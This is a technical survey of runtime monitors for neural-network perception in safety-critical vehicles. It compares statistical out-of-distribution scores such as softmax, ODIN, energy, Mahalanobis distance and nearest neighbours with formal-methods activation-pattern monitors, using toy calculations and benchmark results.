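# Runtime monitors for neural-network perception: formal-methods and statistical approaches compared

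## What a runtime monitor can and cannot check

A runtime monitor runs beside a trained neural network during operation, receives the same inputs, and either accepts each prediction or raises a warning when it looks unreliable. Depending on the surrounding system, a warning may trigger a handover to a human driver, a switch to a simpler controller, or an emergency stop. Perception networks turn camera images or lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses, into a description of a scene, for instance that a pedestrian stands twelve meters ahead. Engineers want to use these networks in cars, trains and aircraft, where testing before deployment cannot cover every scene. As Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box*, a classifier also has to output one of the classes it learned, even when the image shows something else.

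Two research communities build these monitors. Machine learning researchers mostly score how unusual an input is and warn when the score passes a threshold. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, use tools from program analysis and logic. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) compare the two approaches in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial on monitoring deep neural networks (DNNs). They find that the designs are similar, but that the two communities set the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs differently.

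### The pipeline and its errors

In that tutorial's simplified pipeline, a camera or other sensor first forms a digital image. Pre-processing may remove noise or reduce the numerical precision. The network then makes its prediction, and post-processing cleans up the result. An object detector is a network that draws labeled boxes around the things it finds. Its post-processing usually includes non-max suppression, which deletes a box when a higher-scoring box covers much the same area.

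A detector can make four kinds of error on a single image. It can miss an object, report a ghost object that is not there, assign the wrong class (a pedestrian becomes a car), or get the size wrong. A ghost or a misshapen box appears in the output and can be examined, but a missed object leaves nothing to examine. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of lidar-based detection, calls this failure silent because the planning software gets no sign that anything is missing, and the rest of the output may look reasonable.

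### Why the usual method fails

For decades, computer scientists have checked programs while they run, a practice called runtime verification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that follows a system's execution step by step, compares it with a specification, and gives a verdict of true, false or "not yet known". *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler et al., 2025) separates the monitor from the instrumentation, which measures the system's behavior and supplies the monitor with observations. An elevator is easy to monitor. The specification requires the doors to stay closed while the cabin moves, sensors report the state of the doors and the cabin's speed, and the monitor checks these readings against the specification.

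The method depends on a trusted measurement of the state, and perception has no such measurement. Checking the property "the detector reports every pedestrian within thirty meters" requires a list of the pedestrians within thirty meters, and producing that list is the network's job. Human annotators supply the true answer, called the ground truth, during development, but nobody supplies it on the road. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap between the specified safety properties, which concern distances, speeds and clearances, and the monitor's input, which consists only of images.

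Bollig's notes give a small example of an error that no monitor can detect. A system emits the symbol *p* at every step, and an error may occur at some step without changing what the observer receives, so faulty and fault-free runs produce identical observations. If every error instead led to a visible *r* one or two steps later, a monitor could detect it. A missed pedestrian is likewise undetectable for a monitor with access only to the detector's list of boxes in one frame, so the monitor needs another source of information.

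Cheng and colleagues count four.

**Redundancy** compares the network's prediction with one from another sensor. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes two such systems. One maps each object detected by one camera of a stereo pair into the other camera's image and treats a mismatch as a possible missed detection. The other finds the road surface from lidar geometry and compares it with the camera network's output. Extra sensors cost money. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also notes that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so the second prediction may have to come from another network.

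A monitor can use domain knowledge to catch physically implausible detections. If a detected car moves twenty meters between two frames a tenth of a second apart, it would have to be traveling at 200 meters per second, so at least one of the detections is wrong.

Checks for **consistency over time** flag objects that vanish or change class from frame to frame. This works for a pedestrian whom the detector found and then lost, but not for an object that the detector never found, because there are no earlier detections to compare against.

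**Inspecting the network's own activity** works only for neural networks, whereas the other approaches work for any perception software. The idea is that a network processes familiar inputs in familiar ways, so unusual internal values are grounds for suspicion. Most of the monitors compared in the following sections work this way. They measure what Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call a surrogate for correctness, because correctness itself can't be measured directly. A monitor can therefore flag a correct answer or miss a wrong one.

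### Two ways for an input to be strange

Besides wrong outputs, a monitor may look for inputs that the network should never have received, such as random noise instead of an image of a highway. For engineers, these are inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as weather, place and time of day. Statisticians call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. In principle, one can read the ODD from a document, but the training distribution is known only from samples.

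A network's operational design domain (ODD) need not match its training data. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, and defined its ODD as ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set, about 64%, fell inside those ranges. The network was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. A monitor that only checked the ranges rejected fewer than a quarter of these errors, and it also rejected correct predictions amounting to 16% of all test images. Such ranges are hard to write for road traffic, and Cheng and colleagues note that the ODD of a complex system is often only implicit in the collected data. Dario and colleagues use the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) for inputs on which the network errs, whether novel or not.

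### Layers, feature vectors and sets

A neural network with *L* layers is a composition of functions, $f = f^L \circ \dots \circ f^2 \circ f^1$, in which each layer maps one vector to another. In the simplest architecture, every neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

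A monitor usually reads the neuron values of one layer *l*, often close to the output. Henzinger and colleagues assume that inputs produce similar values in such a layer if they belong to the same class, and different values otherwise. The feature vector of an input *x*, written $f^{1 \to l}(x)$, is the result of running *x* through the first *l* layers, with one number for each neuron in layer *l*.

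The monitor uses a set *A* of feature vectors, called the accepted region, and accepts the prediction for *x* exactly when $f^{1 \to l}(x) \in A$. A monitor for a classifier commonly uses a separate set $A_y$ for each class *y* and accepts a prediction of *y* exactly when the feature vector lies in $A_y$. A vector typical of trucks therefore triggers a warning when the network predicts "pedestrian".

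Scores fit the same definition. If $s(v)$ measures how novel a vector *v* is and $\tau$ is the threshold, the accepted region is the set of all *v* with $s(v) \le \tau$. Henzinger and colleagues show this for the most familiar confidence score, the softmax probability that a classifier attaches to its answer. Requiring a probability of at least α is equivalent to monitoring the output layer and accepting only vectors with one coordinate between α and 1. The formal-methods and statistical communities therefore use the same form of check. The edge of the accepted region is the monitor's decision boundary, which is different from the classifier's boundary between classes.

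### False alarms, misses and a treacherous abbreviation

A false alarm occurs when the monitor warns about an input it should have accepted, and a miss occurs when it accepts an input it should have rejected. A monitor could eliminate false alarms by accepting every input, or misses by rejecting every input, but it is hard to keep both low at once.

A score-based monitor has a different pair of error rates at each threshold, and researchers often summarize these in one number, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two novel inputs score 3 and 5. The novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Researchers can also use the AUROC to measure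 how well scores separate erroneous predictions from correct ones.

AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, so it can hide a high miss rate at the threshold in use. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a statistical monitor called ODIN on a network trained to recognize ten kinds of objects in small photographs. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of familiar images. It then missed 4.3% of the images from one novel collection and 50.9% of those from another, a set of house numbers, even though the AUROC for the house numbers was 89.9%.

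A monitor's warnings are less reliable when errors are rare. TRIM, a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, is designed to detect frames in which a lidar detector has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. Its AUROC is 0.704. When set to catch 95% of these frames, it also raises a false alarm on 75.9% of frames without a miss. About 15% of the test frames contain a miss, so a thousand frames would produce roughly 145 correct warnings and 640 false ones. The detector's own confidence did worse, with an AUROC of 0.436, which is below chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top confidence score.

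"False positive rate" has different meanings in the original papers. Henzinger and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a false alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), in which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN, treats familiar inputs as the positive class. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" is therefore a miss rate, the share of novel inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Other papers treat novel inputs as positive, so the same abbreviation means the share of familiar inputs rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of novel ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without stating the change.

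*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still counts familiar inputs as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, defines novel inputs as positive, but it sets its threshold so that the monitor classifies 95% of familiar data correctly, which treats familiar inputs as the positive class. In object detection, a false positive is a box drawn where there is no object, which is an error of the detector, not the monitor. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the score is also reversed, but it changes the false positive rate. Calling the monitor's errors "false alarms" and "misses" avoids the problem.

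### Reaction time

A correct warning can still come too late. Cheng and colleagues consider a driving system that processes 10 frames per second and fails to perceive an object from some moment *t* onward. If the monitor detects the failure only at *t* + Δ, braking starts Δ late. At 50 kilometers per hour, the car covers about 1.4 meters per frame. A consistency check that waits for five suspicious frames in a row to reduce false alarms delays the warning by half a second, during which the car travels about seven meters.

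Gathering evidence usually takes a monitor longer than computation. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues needs less than a millisecond per image, and the part of TRIM that combines successive frames takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. TRIM does somewhat better with a history than with a single frame. In one configuration, extending the window to 3.5 seconds lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 82.6% to 77.4%. The window covers past frames, so it need not delay the warning, but a failure that has just begun appears only in the latest frames. Bollig describes a system in which every error eventually becomes visible but with no limit on how long that takes, and a guarantee of this kind is of little use in a car, which has limited time to react.

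### Five vectors

Later sections use a small data set from Henzinger and colleagues for calculations. A toy network takes two numbers as input, and the monitor observes a layer of two neurons. Five training inputs belong to one class. All the published pairs of inputs and feature vectors fit a layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2)$.

| Input | Weighted sums | Feature vector |
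|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) | (0.02, 0.33) |
| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) | (0.04, 0.30) |
| (0.7, 0.1) | (−0.06, 0.27) | (0, 0.27) |
| (0.8, 0.1) | (−0.08, 0.30) | (0, 0.30) |
| (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.02, 0.39) | (0, 0.39) |

A new input, (0.8, 0.2), has the feature vector (0, 0.36), which is not in the table but lies between two vectors that are. A monitor that accepted only recorded vectors would reject this input, and would reject nearly all real images. The accepted region therefore has to be larger than the set of recorded vectors, and approaches differ in how much larger they make it and on what grounds.

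Some monitors score novelty, for example by a feature vector's distance from the average training vector, and set the alarm threshold where the error rates seem tolerable. Others draw a simple set around every recorded vector, so that no recorded input can cause an alarm. This requires no assumption about how the vectors are distributed. Some formal-methods researchers also prove properties of such a set, for instance that no vector inside it can lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. Others specify acceptable perception over time in a formal language instead of working with the feature vectors. Somebody must be able to write that specification, which *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls an open challenge for systems that act on learned representations.

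## Statistical monitors: score the novelty and set a threshold

Most statistical monitoring scores are post-hoc, meaning they use the outputs or internal values of a trained network without changing its weights. An engineer can use such a score with a publicly available network without retraining it, and some scores do not need the training data either.

A graded score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. A car could slow down at a moderate score and hand over control at a high one. If false alarms are too frequent, the engineer can move the threshold without rebuilding the monitor. Because every method produces a number, researchers can compare them on the same images. Many use OpenOOD, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes as a shared benchmark that supplies familiar images, novel images and trained networks. OpenOOD sorts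 novel images into "near" ones, which resemble the familiar images, and "far" ones, which don't. For a network trained on small photographs of objects, photographs of other objects are near and house numbers are far.

Miss rates in this section assume a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

### Scores from the network's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

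$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The oldest score in this line of work is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of these numbers. A low value triggers a warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

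Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They blamed the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But a monitor only needs familiar images to score higher than novel ones, and on the same noise the AUROC was 90%. The score also separates right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it did so with an AUROC of 93%, even though the wrong answers had an average probability of 80%. It did much worse on novel data that closely resembled the training data. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the AUROC was 61%.

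Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this overconfidence by training classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then giving them 10,000 images of clothing, such as shirts and shoes, from Fashion-MNIST. About 4,000 of the clothing images received a digit label with a probability of 0.95 or more. A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would accept all of them.

ODIN, the monitor from 2017 that missed half of the house numbers in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, was an early attempt to repair this. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant made two changes to the softmax score. They first divided every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

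$$S(x; T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature changes which inputs rank as more confident. When $T$ is large, the score is approximately

$$S(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. The ordinary softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, whereas the high-temperature score depends on the gap between the top logit and the average. Take two inputs with logits (11, 4, 3) and (11, 5, −5). At $T = 1$ the first has the higher score, 0.9988 against 0.9975. At $T = 1000$ the second does, 0.3358 against 0.3350. Even a mild temperature can help. With $T = 3$ and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues filtered out a large part of the clothing images and still accepted the digits about as well as before.

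ODIN's other change is a small adjustment to the image before it is scored:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\right)$$

Each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top score. This is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which nudges pixels to lower the right answer's score. Liang, Li and Srikant found that the nudge tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of novel ones, which widens the gap between them. It requires an extra backward pass and another forward pass through the network. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the two changes together cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped images from another collection.

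They chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each novel collection, using 1,000 of its images, which no engineer can do for novelty that has yet to appear. They reported, however, that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compiles OpenOOD results in which ODIN's AUROC for far images on CIFAR-10 is 88.0%, below the 90.7% of the plain softmax score it was meant to replace. For far images on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, ODIN still leads that score by 89.5% to 85.2%.

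Softmax also throws information away. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (11, 4, 3) and (6, −1, −2) give the same score, 0.9988. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. At temperature 1, it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{f_i(x)}$$

They call this quantity the energy, after a formula in physics, and a high energy triggers a warning. The two inputs above have energies of about −11.0 and −6.0. Liu and colleagues give a real pair from a CIFAR-10 network: a familiar photograph and a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are related by

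$$\log \max_i p_i(x) = E(x) + f_{\max}(x)$$

Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel, and the softmax score loses some of the difference between familiar and novel images.

Energy needs no tuning beyond the threshold, which Liu and colleagues set using only familiar data. Across six datasets of novel images, it lowered their CIFAR-10 network's average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0%. They also argue that high energy means a rare input because energy follows the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary training does not ensure this. The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit for one image would change its energy without changing the loss.

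Later tests suggest that the problem occurs in practice. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) compared scores on ten ImageNet networks. Energy had an average AUROC of 73.9%, against 81.0% for the maximum softmax probability. On the ConvNeXt-B network, the figures were 57.6% and 80.3%.

### Distance from the training data

Other scores measure how far a feature vector lies from the vectors recorded in training. For a single neuron with activation $v$, the natural measure is the z-score, $z = (v - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over the training data. A common rule accepts values of $z$ between −3 and 3.

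In the toy data from Henzinger and colleagues, the five feature vectors have a mean of 0.012 for the first neuron and 0.318 for the second. The standard deviations, calculated by dividing by five, are 0.016 and about 0.041. The three-sigma intervals are −0.036 to 0.060 for the first neuron and 0.196 to 0.440 for the second. All five training vectors and the new vector (0, 0.36) lie inside these intervals.

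Checking neurons one at a time ignores how they vary together. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a vector can be ordinary in each coordinate and still be an unusual combination. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used the Mahalanobis distance, which generalizes the z-score to many dimensions:

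$$M_c(v) = \sqrt{(v - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, describes how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class average, and the accepted region is a set of ellipsoids, one around each average.

The toy data has only one class, with variances of 0.000256 and 0.001656 and a covariance of −0.000096. The distances come out as follows.

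| Feature vector | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.33) | 0.62 |
| (0.04, 0.30) | 1.76 |
| (0, 0.27) | 1.50 |
| (0, 0.30) | 0.94 |
| (0, 0.39) | 1.84 |
| (0, 0.36), new | 1.20 |

The new vector is closer to the average than three of the five training vectors are, so any threshold that accepts all the training data also accepts it. The vector (0.05, 0.43) passes both three-sigma checks, with z-scores of 2.4 and 2.8, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3.93. The distance is this large because both neurons are unusually high at once, and in the training data there is a slight tendency for one to be low when the other is high.

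Lee and colleagues justified the score by assuming that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, with the same covariance for every class. Under that assumption, the squared terms cancel in the probability of each class, leaving a softmax of linear functions, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. They concluded that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. However, a softmax layer can also classify features with other distributions, so its use doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian.

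Their results were strong at the time but depended on additions to the basic distance. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance caught 54.5% of house-number images, against 32.5% for the softmax score and 86.6% for ODIN. Adding an ODIN-style adjustment to the image and combining the distances from several layers raised the 54.5% to 96.4%. In the tables compiled by Yahiaoui and colleagues, the 2018 method has an AUROC of 55.4% for separating ImageNet images from near ones, little better than guessing.

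### What the Gaussian assumption buys

If a neuron's values are Gaussian, 0.27% of familiar inputs fall outside three standard deviations. Without that assumption, the best general statement is Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P\left(|X - \mu| \ge k\sigma\right) \le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

For $k = 3$ the bound is 1/9, or 11.1%, about forty times the Gaussian figure. No tighter bound holds for every distribution, because a neuron whose value equals its mean with probability 8/9, and otherwise lies exactly three standard deviations above or below it, reaches 11.1%. To guarantee 0.27% for any distribution, the interval would have to extend 19.2 standard deviations to each side, and the monitor would miss far more novel inputs.

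The difference grows with the number of neurons. For $d$ neurons, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar vector averages $d$ under any distribution, so the chance of a distance of at least $k$ is at most $d/k^2$. To guarantee at most 5% false alarms from a layer of 512 neurons, an engineer can set the threshold at 23.8 if the distribution is Gaussian, but must set it at 101 when using the general bound.

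Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality over an arbitrary Gaussian assumption, and the toy data gives reasons to doubt that assumption. ReLU has set three of the first neuron's five values to exactly zero, which a Gaussian would not produce. The lower end of the neuron's three-sigma interval, −0.036, is a value the neuron can never take. In any set of $n$ numbers, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the set's mean, which is two for a set of five. All five vectors would therefore pass the three-sigma check whatever their distribution, so their passing is no evidence for the Gaussian assumption. Chebyshev's inequality also has a weakness here, because it uses the true mean and standard deviation, which five vectors can only roughly estimate.

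Real features fail the assumption too. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard test of normality to the feature vectors of a trained network, and it rejected a Gaussian distribution for each class. They proposed a score that assumes no particular distribution. It scales every feature vector to length one, keeps all the training vectors, and measures the distance from a new vector $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among them:

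$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The toy vectors illustrate the idea with $k = 1$ and no scaling. The new vector (0, 0.36) lies 0.03 from the nearest training vector, (0, 0.39). It looks ordinary because no two training vectors are closer together than 0.03, and (0, 0.39) lies 0.063 from the nearest other training vector.

In tests with a CIFAR-10 network and five novel collections, nearest neighbors had an average miss rate of 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis miss rates also varied more between collections, from 6% to 84%, compared with 19% to 48% for nearest neighbors. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect therefore has good reason to prefer nearest neighbors. The drawback is that the monitor has to store and search the training vectors, although Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions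 of images.

### Which scores lead now

The best choice in 2025 and 2026 depends on the network. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, a strong choice is SCALE, a method from 2024 that rescales the feature vector before computing the energy. It compares the sum of all the neuron values $v_i$ with the sum of the largest ones, those above a chosen percentile $P$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\, v_i > P} v_i}$$

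SCALE then multiplies the whole vector by $e^r$. If the largest half counts as "large", the values (4, 3, 2, 1) give $r = 10/7 \approx 1.43$, and the values (9, 1, 0, 0) give $r = 1$. Novel images tend to activate a few neurons very strongly, which makes $r$ smaller and the rescaled confidence lower. On ResNet-50, a common convolutional network for ImageNet, SCALE has the highest AUROC in the tables of Yahiaoui and colleagues, with 96.5% for far images and 81.4% for near ones, compared with 85.2% and 76.0% for the plain softmax score.

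SCALE does badly on many transformers, newer networks that relate patches of an image to one another. Their feature vectors contain negative values, which cancel positive ones in the sums, so $r$ is no longer meaningful. On the transformer SwinV2-B, Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 51.2% for SCALE, against 81.8% for the softmax score. They fixed the problem by summing absolute values, and added a penalty for neurons whose contribution counts against the predicted class. The resulting score had an average AUROC of 85.8% over their ten networks, the best of the thirteen scores in their main comparison, but its average miss rate was still 52.8%.

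Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score, which needs no training data, remains behind methods that measure distances to training features. Those methods have improved a good deal since 2018. Mahalanobis++, from 2025, scales feature vectors to length one before measuring the distance. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, go further with a score called VarRatio. They compute the squared distance $d_c$ to every class average and combine the smallest with the variance across classes:

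$$S = \log \min_c d_c - \log \mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

VarRatio beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks and has no constant to tune. Its average AUROC over eleven ImageNet networks was 89.1%. But Yahiaoui and colleagues, who also turn box monitors into graded scores, note that no score is best in every setting. On CIFAR-10, for example, SCALE does worse than the softmax baseline, and nearest neighbors do better than both.

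Lee and Kang also tested how far a score can be tuned before its results become misleading. The usual procedure fits a score on half the images of a novel collection and tests it on the other half. Lee and Kang compared this with a stricter procedure, which fits the score on some novel collections and tests it on a different one. A linear score fitted to the feature vectors of ImageNet networks fell from 98.9% to 91.7% under the stricter procedure. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% that VarRatio reached without fitting. The fitted score had mostly learned to recognize a particular collection, which is of little use on the road.

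Tuning one constant on OpenOOD's validation collection caused no such drop on either benchmark. Tuning it on the test collection, as Liang, Li and Srikant did with ODIN's two constants, inflated the AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Designers of most of these monitors choose the threshold that accepts, say, 95% of a set of familiar inputs, rather than using a Gaussian formula. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does this for nearest neighbors. It computes the neighbor distance of each of $n$ reference inputs, sorts the distances, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the desired rate of false alarms. A small refinement, called conformal calibration, adds a formal guarantee on that rate.

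The engineer sets aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the score, and computes their novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. When a new input arrives with score $s$, the monitor computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

This p-value is the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. The monitor warns when $p \le \alpha$. With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, it warns when at most four of them score at least as high as the new input.

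The guarantee is that a familiar input causes a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof requires only that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. When all $n + 1$ scores are ranked from highest to lowest, the new score is then equally likely to occupy each place. The monitor warns only when the new score is among the top $\alpha(n+1)$ places, rounded down, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Ties can only raise $p$, so they make warnings rarer. The guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the distribution, the accuracy of the network or the quality of the score.

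With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with fewer than 19 can never warn at the 5% level. With five, the smallest p-value would be 1/6, or 16.7%. The five toy vectors could not be used for calibration anyway, because they also determined the mean and covariance, which makes their distances smaller than those of fresh inputs. The nearest-neighbor threshold has a milder version of the same problem, because each reference input is both a neighbor and a calibration point.

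The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets and over all familiar inputs. An engineer has only one calibration set, so a monitor's actual rate may differ from 5%. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the actual rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for 99 calibration inputs and 0.7 for 999. The rate can also be much higher for some kinds of familiar input than for others. If a tenth of familiar inputs are night scenes, a monitor that rejects half of the night scenes and no other familiar inputs meets the 5% limit.

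Driving data can also violate the exchangeability condition. Successive video frames resemble each other, so a familiar but awkward scene can set off a long run of false alarms. If the calibration images come from summer and the car drives in winter, the condition fails and the bound no longer applies, even if the engineer counts winter as part of the operational design domain. Cheng and colleagues describe a related use of calibration data in monitors that predict whether a system will satisfy a temporal specification.

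Conformal calibration gives no bound on misses, because the proof uses only familiar inputs. If the score were a random number that ignored the image, the calibrated monitor would still meet its guarantee of false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, but it would also accept 95% of novel ones. A real score can do worse. Kim and colleagues tested ASH-S, an older relative of SCALE, on the SwinV2-B transformer, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. It missed 99.1% of the novel images because it ranked most of them as more familiar than the familiar ones.

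A bound on misses would require some assumption about the novel inputs, and there is no agreed distribution to sample them from. Researchers can measure the miss rate on a particular collection, but Lee and Kang's results show that such rates can transfer poorly to another. Some detectors come with a proof, but it covers only small changes to given images. Kim and colleagues caution that no out-of-distribution detector strictly guarantees coverage, and that none should be the only safeguard where the stakes are high.

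## Enclosing the training data: recorded on-off patterns of neurons

Formal-methods researchers require the accepted region to contain every recorded feature vector, whereas a statistical monitor rejects some familiar inputs by design. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, met this requirement by recording only whether each neuron is on (1), with a value above zero, or off (0). They reasoned that a neuron close to the output stands for some high-level feature of the image, which ReLU either passes on or suppresses. The string of ones and zeros recorded for an input is its activation pattern.

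To build the monitor, an engineer runs the training images through the trained network again. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, the engineer adds the on-off pattern it produced to a set for that class. In operation, the monitor looks up each new pattern in the set for the predicted class and warns if it isn't there. In one illustration, the network labels a scooter as a car, and the monitor warns because no correctly classified training image of a car produced the same pattern. Leaving out misclassified images keeps the monitor from accepting a known mistake, but it also means some training images can cause a warning.

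The five toy vectors from Henzinger and colleagues have the patterns 11, 11, 01, 01 and 01, so the record is {11, 01}. The monitor accepts the new vector (0, 0.36) because its pattern is 01. It also accepts (0.05, 0.43), which had a Mahalanobis distance of 3.93, and would accept (50, 400), because a pattern contains no magnitudes. Henzinger and colleagues give four more vectors from a second class, such as (0.52, 0.48), all with the pattern 11. If the network mistook one of those inputs for the first class, the monitor would accept it.

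A layer of forty neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and the monitor can accept any selection of them. With two neurons, for example, it could accept 01 and 10 but reject 11. No single ellipsoid can do this, because an ellipsoid that contains a vector of each accepted kind also contains the points between them, which have pattern 11.

### Widening the record

With a record of exact patterns, one neuron that switches on unexpectedly is enough to cause a warning. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka therefore also accept patterns close to a recorded one. They measure closeness by the Hamming distance $H(p, p')$, the number of positions at which two patterns differ. If $Z_c^0$ is the set of recorded patterns for class $c$, the comfort zone of radius $\gamma$ is

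$$Z_c^{\gamma} = \{\, p : H(p, p') \le \gamma \text{ for some } p' \in Z_c^0 \,\}$$

In a layer of 40 neurons, each recorded pattern puts 41 patterns in the zone at $\gamma = 1$ (itself and 40 neighbors) and 821 at $\gamma = 2$. A zone can easily become too wide. In the toy data, $\gamma = 1$ already admits all four possible patterns, so the monitor never warns. Sateesan and Dushku (2026) calculate in *TERMon* that with 24 bits and a radius of 10, a single recorded pattern covers 27.1% of all patterns.

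There is some mathematical reason to treat Hamming distance as a measure of similarity. Once the pattern of a ReLU layer is fixed, the layer and the one after it compute a linear function of their input (leaving constants aside). This function has the matrix $W_2 D W_1$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the pattern's bits on its diagonal. Switching neuron $j$ on or off changes the matrix by

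$$\pm\, u_j w_j^\top$$

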